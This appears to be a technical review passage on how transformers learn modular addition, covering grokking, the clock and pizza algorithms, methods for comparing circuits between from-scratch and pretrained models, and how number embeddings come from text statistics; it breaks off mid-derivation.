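# Algorithmic tasks in language-model pretraining and fine-tuning, and the circuits that result

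## From-scratch circuits and the designs that add language

An algorithmic task is one whose correct answers follow from an exact rule, such as adding two numbers, counting the items in a list or checking that every opening bracket has a partner. Researchers who study how neural networks compute often train small networks on such tasks. A favourite is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes simple synthetic tasks as convenient because the experimenter controls the training data exactly, already knows algorithms that solve the problem, and can check every output. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize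 or Generalize?*, compare the resulting models to fruit flies in neuroscience, small enough to map connection by connection.

Researchers have traced how small networks trained only on modular addition compute their answers, and can describe the circuit, meaning the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. A language model taught the same task already has, or is also acquiring, a great deal of other machinery for predicting text, so it may or may not end up with the same circuit. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) call it a natural hypothesis that language models answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" with an algorithm like the small networks' one. They then show that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, computes an ordinary sum first and then converts it to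 a month. They did not train the model further on modular sums, so their result leaves open what circuit such training would produce.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The transformer then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at each position in the sequence is the starting value of that position's residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to.

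Every layer adds to that total twice. First, its attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others, then brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons, then transforms each position on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of models, gives the two steps as h′ = h + Attn(h) and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h is the residual stream on entry to the layer, and omits a rescaling step for simplicity. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction. Because each component only adds to the stream, a researcher can delete one component's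 contribution, or replace it with that component's contribution from a different input, and see how the scores change. Most of the evidence about circuits comes from interventions of this kind.

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in passages from a large body of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that this objective does little to determine how a model meets it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, narrower dataset. A from-scratch model, by contrast, starts from random weights and trains only on the algorithmic task.

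### The reference case

The standard example of a from-scratch model comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. The input has the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, each a single token. The training set held 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and the rest formed the test set. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training set.

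The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for a long time and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training examples is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that it was discovered by accident, after a researcher forgot to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

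Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed much more gradually than its accuracy curve suggests. For roughly the first 1,400 epochs it memorised its training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 a general method formed in the weights, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped in a clean-up phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised. Weight decay, a term in the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights, drives this process. It favours the general method, which gets the answers right with smaller weights than a memorised table needs. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok at all. Because a circuit can form with so little effect on test accuracy, finding out which circuit a model contains requires examining its internals.

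### The clock algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the network's method its usual name, the clock algorithm. P is the modulus, and k is a whole-number frequency that sets how many times the numbers 0 to P − 1 wind around a circle. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The embedding matrix places a on a circle at the angle 2πka/P, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b.
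2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 2πk(a+b)/P. School trigonometry supplies the recipe: cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices turn the summed angle back by c's own angle and take the cosine of what is left. They add up the results over the frequencies in use:

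score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/P)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens at every frequency at once when a+b−c is a multiple of P, which is to say when c is the right answer. (In the trained network each cosine also has a weight of its own.)

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face with 30° between adjacent numbers. The number 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The candidate 2 scores cos 0° = 1, while 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. But 1 and 3 are each only 30° away from 2 and score 0.87. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer's neighbours would score above 0.998, so it would hardly stand out.

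A second frequency widens the margin. With k = 5, each step of 1 is a turn of 150°, so 8 lands at 120° (after three full turns) and 6 at 180°. Their sum is 300°, which is also where 2 lies. The right answer scores another 1, for a total of 2. The neighbours 1 and 3 are 150° away and score −0.87, which cancels their score from the first frequency. The next-highest answers are now 0 and 4, with a total of 1, so the margin has grown from 0.13 to 1. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason why trained networks use several frequencies: waves that agree only at the right answer separate it clearly from the others without large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

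The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and their evidence for the algorithm goes beyond finding circles. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the network's errors grew sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, fell by 70%. Few claims about circuits in language models have support this complete. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit, and that larger models have more and larger circuits. Small networks also don't always learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues found closely related transformers that use a different procedure, the "pizza", which complicates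 any test of whether two models share a circuit.

### Three ways to bring in language

Researchers have added language to this picture in three ways, which differ in the order in which the model meets text and task.

*Mixing* puts algorithmic examples and natural text into the same training stream. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), an early example, trained two small language models, NanoGPT and GPT-2, on the works of Shakespeare together with varying numbers of ordinary addition examples. In a mixed run, the model starts without fully formed circuits for either kind of data, and both kinds shape the weights together.

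*Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained language model further on the algorithmic task, so the model starts with whatever it has already learned about numbers. An experiment without any text suggests that this prior learning may not always help. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) took frozen parts from networks that had grokked one modular operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) and put them in a network learning the same operation or another one. In some combinations, the inherited parts hindered grokking even with 90% of the pairs available for training. Inherited transformer layers made subtraction hard to learn even when they came from a network that had grokked subtraction. Freezing makes this a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning, which can adjust inherited weights that don't suit the task.

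*Procedural pretraining*, also known as pre-pretraining, reverses the order by training the model first on data generated by simple rules and then on text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used balanced brackets, sorting, copying and similar sequence tasks for the first stage, but not modular addition. All weights stay trainable in both stages. In their experiments with text, though, they reset the token embeddings to random values between the stages, because the symbols of the first stage have no counterpart in the vocabulary of the second. A model that had learned modular addition first would lose the circles of step 1 of the clock circuit in this reset, because they are in the embedding matrix, and only the later steps could carry over.

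### What differs from the small network

In the reference network, the token for 57 starts as one of 113 arbitrary symbols with no built-in order, and training can arrange them on whatever circles suit the task. A pretrained model has already processed "57" in prices, dates and page numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the number embeddings of several kinds of language model contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as one might expect from text written in decimal notation. These are Fourier features, directions or planes in a model's activations that vary as a sine or cosine of the number. The clock algorithm uses the same kind of feature, but these periods are wrong for most moduli. A wave of period 10 does not return to its starting point after 113 steps, so it cannot serve as one of the circles for addition modulo 113, though it would fit a modulus of 10 exactly. What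 a pretrained model does with modular addition could therefore depend on the modulus in a way that it doesn't in a from-scratch model.

The tokenizer also affects whether step 1 of the clock algorithm is a simple lookup. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so with a modulus of 113 every number has its own embedding, as in the small network. Other set-ups split numbers into digits, as Jiang and colleagues did in their tests on ordinary addition. A model that receives 57 as the two tokens "5" and "7" has no single embedding for 57 and must first combine the digits.

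The reference network can use all its weights for modular addition, but in a language model addition competes for weights with grammar, facts and everything else that lowers the prediction error. The mix of training data seems to affect how tasks share those weights. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), a transformer that learned two sub-tasks in a balanced, interleaved stream used the same attention block for both, while an imbalanced curriculum produced two circuits that only partly overlapped. Natural text is far more varied than two sub-tasks, but the finding suggests that the proportion and timing of sums in a mixed stream could determine whether addition gets its own circuit.

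The largest difference is perhaps in how often each model sees its data. The small network saw each of its 3,830 training pairs 40,000 times. Language-model pretraining passes over most of its data about once (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*), although the same short sum can appear in many documents. Weight decay also differs, and grokking is sensitive to it. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small models to tell whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised. With more, they generalised late, then at once as it increased further, and with too much they learned nothing. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking hold in large-scale pretraining.

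Something similar to grokking may nonetheless occur in language-model pretraining. Li and colleagues followed ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters, and found that scores on benchmarks in mathematics, code and question answering rose well after the loss on related training text had levelled off. The delay varied between groups of data, so the model did not grok everything at once. Benchmark scores are a much less precise measure of generalization than held-out pairs from one addition table. The similarity is also only in timing, which does not show whether anything like a clock circuit forms inside the model.

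### Possible outcomes

A language model that learns modular addition could rebuild the toy circuit by forming new circles with the right periods and adding angles on them. The circuit could plausibly coexist with other computations. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer that adds modulo a fixed number when some of the terms are variables, so it must look up values as well as add. The addition remained in a separable module. Given only what the second layer's attention passes on from the two numbers, that layer's MLP alone got 99.94% of all pairs of constants right. However, looking up variables is much less demanding than modelling English.

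The model could instead *reuse machinery it already has*. Llama-3.1-8B does this with months, weekdays and hours, and fine-tuning might need to add little more than the last step, which reduces the ordinary sum to its remainder. A *hybrid* would combine old and new parts, for instance by reading numbers through the pretrained embeddings and adding them on newly learned circles. Mixtures are plausible because networks don't necessarily rely on a single method. Zhong and colleagues often found several imperfect copies of an algorithm running in parallel within one small network, and Beckmann and Queloz see general mechanisms coexisting with cruder shortcuts in language models.

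The remaining possibility is *memorisation*, which is hard to rule out. A table of 12,769 answers is small for a model with billions of parameters, and high accuracy on randomly held-out pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, since nearly every such pair has close neighbours in the training set. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) tests this on addition modulo 59, where earlier work had found circular solutions. It changes only the train-test split, choosing test pairs that form a solid square in the table of a and b, so that the most similar cases are missing from training. A network that had fully learned the clock should still answer correctly, because the score it gives an answer c depends only on a+b−c and each number still appears in many other training pairs. The paper concludes that even where grokking happens, success on unseen sums may still depend on having seen similar ones.

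## When two models count as having the same circuit

Suppose a fine-tuned language model and a small network trained from scratch both add correctly modulo 113. Whether they have the same circuit depends on how closely they must match. They could give the same answers and make the same errors. They could also represent numbers in the same way, perhaps on circles. If they take the same steps from those representations to the answer, they share an algorithm. If corresponding attention heads and neurons carry out those steps, they share components too. A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the next, and each level needs its own kind of evidence.

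### Same answers, different representations

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, varying their width and the strength of their attention. Only 34% of these networks met a strict cut-off for arranging the number embeddings in clean circles. Many of the others also reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, with embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% met the cut-off.

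In a language model, researchers usually look for circles by computing the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1, the spectrum at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

and the power at ν is the squared length of F(ν). Embeddings that vary regularly with period T produce a spike at ν = 1/T. To capture repeating patterns of any shape, *Convergent Evolution* adds up the power at 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T. This total is the period-T power.

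A more direct test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the remainder of n modulo T from e(n). It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and picks the remainder with the highest result. Because guessing gets 1/T of the answers right, the usual score is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Chance gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%. With T = 10, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%.

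*Convergent Evolution* proves that a spike is necessary for linearly separable remainders but not sufficient. If the period-T power is zero, the embeddings of every remainder class have the same average, and straight boundaries cannot fully separate classes whose averages coincide. In the other direction, the period-T power can be as large as one likes while no linear probe does noticeably better than chance. (The paper words the first half more strongly, as no linear probe beating chance. That fails for lopsided classes. If three even numbers all sit at 0 and three odd ones at −1, −1 and 2, both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 gets five of the six right.)

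A spike can be misleading. For example, each number n from 0 to 8 can be written as n = r + 3m, where r is its remainder modulo 3, and given the one-dimensional embedding e(n) = r + Bm.

| Remainder | Numbers | e(n) with B = 0.1 | e(n) with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 2.1, 2.2 | 2, 3, 4 |

With B = 0.1, cuts at 0.6 and 1.6 separate the three classes perfectly. With B = 1, the classes overlap, and the numbers 2, 4 and 6 all map to the value 2. No classifier can get more than five of the nine numbers right, because there are only five distinct values and it can give each value only one label. If the list ran to 998, the limit would be 335 out of 999, which is practically chance.

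The period-3 power is 6 in both cases because it depends only on the class averages. The term Bm shifts all three averages equally, so they stay 1 apart. But a larger B increases the scatter within each class. The variance between classes is 100 times the variance within them when B = 0.1, and the two are equal when B = 1.

*Convergent Evolution* found the same gap between two models of around 300 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer and the other an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had more period-10 power than the transformer. Yet a probe for the remainder modulo 10 reached a κ of 85% on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM. Along the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of between-class to within-class variance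 was two orders of magnitude smaller than the transformer's. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like the transformer's raised its κ to 39%. The training text matters as well. A spike at the right period is therefore weak evidence that a language model has circles on which it could add angles.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the remainder can be decoded from the embedding. The later layers may never use it, and testing whether they do requires an intervention.

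### Testing for an algorithm

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. A component is necessary if accuracy collapses when it is ablated, and sufficient if accuracy survives when everything else is ablated. Neither result identifies the algorithm, since different algorithms can depend on the same MLP.

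*Activation patching* copies internal activity from a model's run on one input into its run on another. With well-chosen inputs, this can reveal which quantity the activity carries. For example, a model computing 8 + 6 modulo 12 should answer 2, and researchers can copy in one component's activity from a run on 10 + 7. If the answer changes to 5, the component carries the sum, because 10 + 7 = 17, which is 5 modulo 12. If it changes to 3, the component carries only the second number, because 8 + 7 = 15, which is 3 modulo 12. If the answer doesn't change, either the component carries neither quantity in a form that affects the answer, or another component compensates for the change.

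To test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, researchers use a framework called causal abstraction. They write the algorithm with an intermediate variable v, such as the sum modulo 12. The network implements the algorithm if some part of its activity behaves like v under patching. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out one strict version, which requires a set of neurons whose replacement has the same effect on the output as replacing v, for every pair of inputs. This is often too strict, because a network can spread a variable over many neurons that also do other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to handle such cases. It has three steps.

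1. Pick two inputs and run the algorithm on the first with the value of v from the second. This gives the expected answer.
2. Describe the network's activity on both inputs with a new set of axes. Along a few of these axes, replace the first input's values with the second's, and let the network finish its computation.
3. Adjust the axes by gradient descent until the network's answers match the expected ones.

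Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's after such swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" strategy, in which the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for where the network implements it. DAS can therefore provide evidence for a proposed algorithm, but it won't discover an unexpected one.

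A high score is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm when the map between them is more flexible, because a powerful enough map could compute v itself from the raw inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that users of DAS treat a well-fitting map as sufficient evidence. Running the same search on an untrained network is a sensible control.

DAS also cannot separate algorithms that predict the same outcome for every swap, as happens in modular addition. Llama-3.1-8B's method with months, *sum-then-reduce*, has the ordinary sum a+b as its intermediate variable. The clock algorithm uses the angle of a+b, which determines only the remainder. Swapping either variable gives the same final answer, so both hypotheses would score equally well. A better test would use a variable that only one algorithm has, such as the units digit of the ordinary sum, which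 the clock algorithm does not represent. With a modulus of 113, 70 + 60 = 130 gives the answer 17. If a sum-then-reduce model stores digits separately, swapping in the units digit of 2 + 3 = 5 should turn 130 into 135 and the answer into 22.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues also made the best-known claim that networks can share a representation without sharing an algorithm. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention is constant, weighting all positions equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The clock algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do when it responds to the input. Constant attention can only average the two points, so they described a different algorithm for that network, the "pizza" algorithm.

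1. Place a and b on a circle, as the clock does.
2. Average the two points. The result lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(πk(a−b)/P)| from the centre.
3. Double the angle of this midpoint in the MLP. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, can compute them easily.
4. Compare the doubled angle with the angle of every candidate answer c.

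score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a−b)/P)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/P)

On an ordinary clock face, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°. Their midpoint is at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2 on the clock, is at 30°, and doubling again gives 60°. The method fails for 1 + 7 because these numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double.

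This weakness gives the pizza algorithm a recognisable pattern of errors. Both of the main networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed add perfectly when intact. When reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network got 33% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles each, the constant-attention network reached 91% and the standard one 100%. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's single-circle scores, against 75% for the clock formula. The doubling step had less support. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed it by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, without working out how the MLP does the doubling.

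Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that these are two algorithms. They grouped all the MLP neurons that respond to the same frequency and studied the total input that each neuron receives. In both kinds of network, this input is close to

cos(2πka/P + φ) + cos(2πkb/P + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases, which set the values of a and b that excite it most. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group responds only to the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza's midpoint on a larger scale. If the phases are independent, the group keeps the two points separate. Under neither condition does it contain the clock's finished angle. Across hundreds of networks trained with a modulus of 59, the phases mostly matched, with standard and constant attention alike. In the actual clock and pizza networks that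 Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group's input.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) reports that both architectures also contain clock-like interactions, in later layers and in the output scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared method more abstractly. For each frequency, the neurons pick out a set of candidate answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one in every set. The paper compares this method to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points, which a programmer can implement with a queue or a linked list. On this account, clock and pizza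 likewise differ only in implementation.

The evidence that standard networks also form midpoints seems strong, since it comes from the original networks as well as many new ones. But the damaged networks still differ in their errors. Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and researchers have to decide that before making a comparison with a language model. A test that required a strict clock, with the angle sum complete before the MLP, would apparently reject even the small networks for which researchers first described the clock. A looser test could require circles with suitable periods and scores that follow cos(2πk(a+b−c)/P), both of which clock and pizza share.

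### Same algorithm, different components

The components of a from-scratch network with one layer have no obvious counterparts in a language model with 32. A comparison at this level makes more sense between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version, or between two tasks in one model. Patching every component separately takes one run each, so researchers usually estimate the effects. A standard method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It takes an input x, such as 47 + 63, and a corrupted version x′ with different numbers, and scores each component c as

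score(c) = (activity of c on x′ − activity of c on x) · (average gradient)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the component's activity would alter the log-probability of the correct answer. EAP-IG averages it over several points on the straight line from one input to the other, because a gradient near zero at x can hide the effect of a larger change. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring components or connections as the circuit. To compare two circuits they often use the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number in either.

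Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how far such circuits characterise a task. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including ordinary two-digit addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components, where a component was an attention head or a whole MLP block. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. This task circuit covered a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example, so circuits were highly consistent across examples. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons, the median was 4%.

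They then ablated each circuit and, as a control, a random set of components outside it, matched in number and type. Removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the control set on five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic. That meets the usual standard for having found a task's circuit, but removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which seem to be necessary for nearly everything. Neuron-level circuits were much more task-specific, with a difference of 29 points.

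For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also removed only the components that appeared in one circuit and not in the other. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For every other task, removing the exclusive components hurt accuracy on the remaining tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Ordinary addition may therefore be a better subject for this kind of comparison than most language tasks.

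The choice of method strongly affects which circuit is found. EAP-IG and the related technique of relevance patching produced circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of just 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that EAP-IG circuits can also differ substantially between runs on the same data. Its own procedure, for image classifiers, produced circuits that overlapped by 0.97 on average across repeated runs, so better methods can reduce this variation.

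Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are different either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits shared 96 of 2,351 connections (4.1%), and each completed every sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero. However, a search that rewards good performance may assemble a circuit that the intact model doesn't rely on. Removing either circuit left over 90% of the other in place, yet accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names.

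A better test of whether two circuits do the same job is to run each on the other's inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends such transfer tests after finding that circuits with an overlap of only 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran them on variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the circuit is active. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. Ordinary addition did comparatively well, with three of its five pairs transferring in both directions and none failing in both. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither,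 so overlap alone would have been a poor guide to transfer.

Transfer tests can miss a difference in mechanism when the inputs are mixed, because one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits extracted from each task separately didn't transfer. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, and the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit for modular addition could also contain two mechanisms if the model handled sums below the modulus, which need no reduction, differently from the rest.

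### How much from-scratch models vary

Small networks trained on the same modular sums also differ, even when they learn the same kind of feature. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) scaled networks' initial weights so that some grokked addition modulo 113 and others learned it steadily. In both groups, a typical neuron responded mainly to one frequency. But for some settings the steady learners packed these features into far fewer weights, so many more weights could be removed before accuracy fell. Language-model training may be closer to steady learning. If so, differences between a language model and a grokked network could come entirely from how the networks were trained, rather than from language.

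Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what stays the same despite such variation. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a model's activity that is sufficient for a task and whose removal reduces accuracy to near chance. His method finds directions along which the activity varies strongly and to which the output is sensitive, then tests them by ablation. In one experiment, three small transformers learned to predict sequences of four symbols in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous symbol. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each had a three-dimensional core, and the cores lay at angles of 75° to 90° to each other, so they would have seemed unrelated if compared directly. But after the best linear change of coordinates, their activity correlated at about 0.99. The update rules he fitted inside the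 cores also matched the process that generated the sequences.

He then trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. All of them grokked, and in the core of each, adding 1 acted as a set of rotations. The rotation speeds, which correspond to the clock's frequencies, differed between runs and changed with the length of training. When he trained ten times longer with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and used nearly all 26 possible frequencies. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so spreading a task over more rotations lowers the penalty. For example, one rotation of strength 1 adds 1 to the sum, while two of strength ½ add ½ in total. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their theory gives the number of frequencies that is enough for a clear margin but sets no upper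 limit, so the two results are compatible.

This makes a list of frequencies a bad criterion for comparing circuits in language models. With a modulus of 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the reference network of Nanda and colleagues used five. Two networks that each picked five at random would share about 0.4 frequencies on average (5 × 5 / 56). A fine-tuned model with five other frequencies would look just like another network trained from scratch.

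A fair test therefore needs several from-scratch networks and several pretrained models that learn the same sums, with the same modulus, number tokens and, ideally, architecture. For each pair, researchers could measure how well the cores align after a linear change of coordinates, or how well an alignment search fitted to one algorithm works in both. Schiffman has compared cores across six pretrained language models, on grammatical agreement and the two-name task, so the approach extends beyond toy networks. If pretrained and from-scratch models differ no more than from-scratch models differ from each other, there is no evidence that pretraining led to a different circuit.

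If fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint repeatedly arrived at the same frequencies, while the frequencies varied randomly across from-scratch runs, number structure learned from text would be the likely cause. However, the fine-tuning runs also share their initial weights, which could make them similar even without any influence from language. A control for this is a group of from-scratch runs that start from the same random weights but see the training examples in different orders.

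## Number representations learned from text and from arithmetic

A pretrained model already has embeddings for numbers when it starts to learn modular addition, and their content may determine which circuit is easiest to build. *Convergent Evolution* investigates where that content comes from. It trained the same transformer design, with about 300 million parameters, many times on altered versions of one body of text and, in separate runs, only on ordinary sums. In the text runs, the models trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using the Llama 3 tokenizer.

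### Periods that come from number frequencies

The most extreme alteration replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, preserving each number's overall frequency but removing any connection to the words and numbers around it. A model trained on this text still had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, almost identical to those of the model trained on the original text, but a linear probe for the last digit (the number modulo 10) did no better than chance.

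The spikes survive because how often numbers appear in text is itself periodic. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used a search engine in December 2004 to count the pages containing each whole number up to 100,000. They found regularly spaced peaks, and numbers ending in 0 were much more common than the rest. A peak at every tenth number has a frequency of 1/10, which is a period of 10. Because the peaks are sharp, their Fourier spectrum also contains the multiples 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10. The frequency 2/10 is a period of 5, and 5/10 is a period of 2. People's preference for multiples of 10 is therefore enough to produce all three spikes. *Convergent Evolution* found the same spikes in the number counts from its training text, with no model involved.

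Number frequencies probably enter the embeddings through the output. These transformers use tied embeddings, meaning that the embedding matrix also serves as the unembedding matrix, so a number's score is the dot product of its embedding with the final residual stream. Common numbers need higher scores on average, so their embeddings come to contain some information about frequency. However, frequency is a poor guide to the last digit, because it does little to distinguish an ending of 3 from an ending of 7 and also falls as numbers get larger.

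### Remainders that come from context

Other alterations removed less. One replaced the numbers in each passage with an unbroken run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, so a list such as "10, 20, 30" could stay intact but no longer fitted the words around it. Another left the text unchanged but divided each sequence into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers and blocked attention between segments. A third cut the sequences into short windows. The table gives Cohen's κ for a linear probe on held-out numbers.

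| Training text | What the numbers still appear with | κ, modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Words and other numbers, up to 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Words and a few other numbers | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Words and one other number | 53.0% |
| One number per segment | Words only | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby words and numbers | 72.0% |
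| Windows of 8 tokens | Nearby words and numbers | 51.7% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | One adjacent token | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | Other numbers, unrelated words | 28.8% |
| Random draws | Nothing informative | Chance |

The probe correctly identifies the last digit of about 87% of unseen numbers for the original model and 36% after swapping, compared with 10% for guessing. Models seem to learn more about last digits from words alone than from other numbers alone, and the original model's accuracy depends on both. Even a single adjacent token helps a lot, perhaps because percent signs, units and decimal points appear with different kinds of numbers. A segment ends halfway to the next number, so isolating numbers also shortens the text around them, and some of the drop to 45.0% may come from the missing words.

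Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how co-occurrence in text can produce waves at all. They start from simple word-embedding models, which learn from a table M of how much more often two words appear together than chance predicts. For the months, the entry for two words depends almost entirely on the distance d between them in the calendar, so M = C(d) for some function C. The main directions of such a table are sines and cosines. The embedding of month i then contains the pair

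√λₖ cos(2πki/12), √λₖ sin(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

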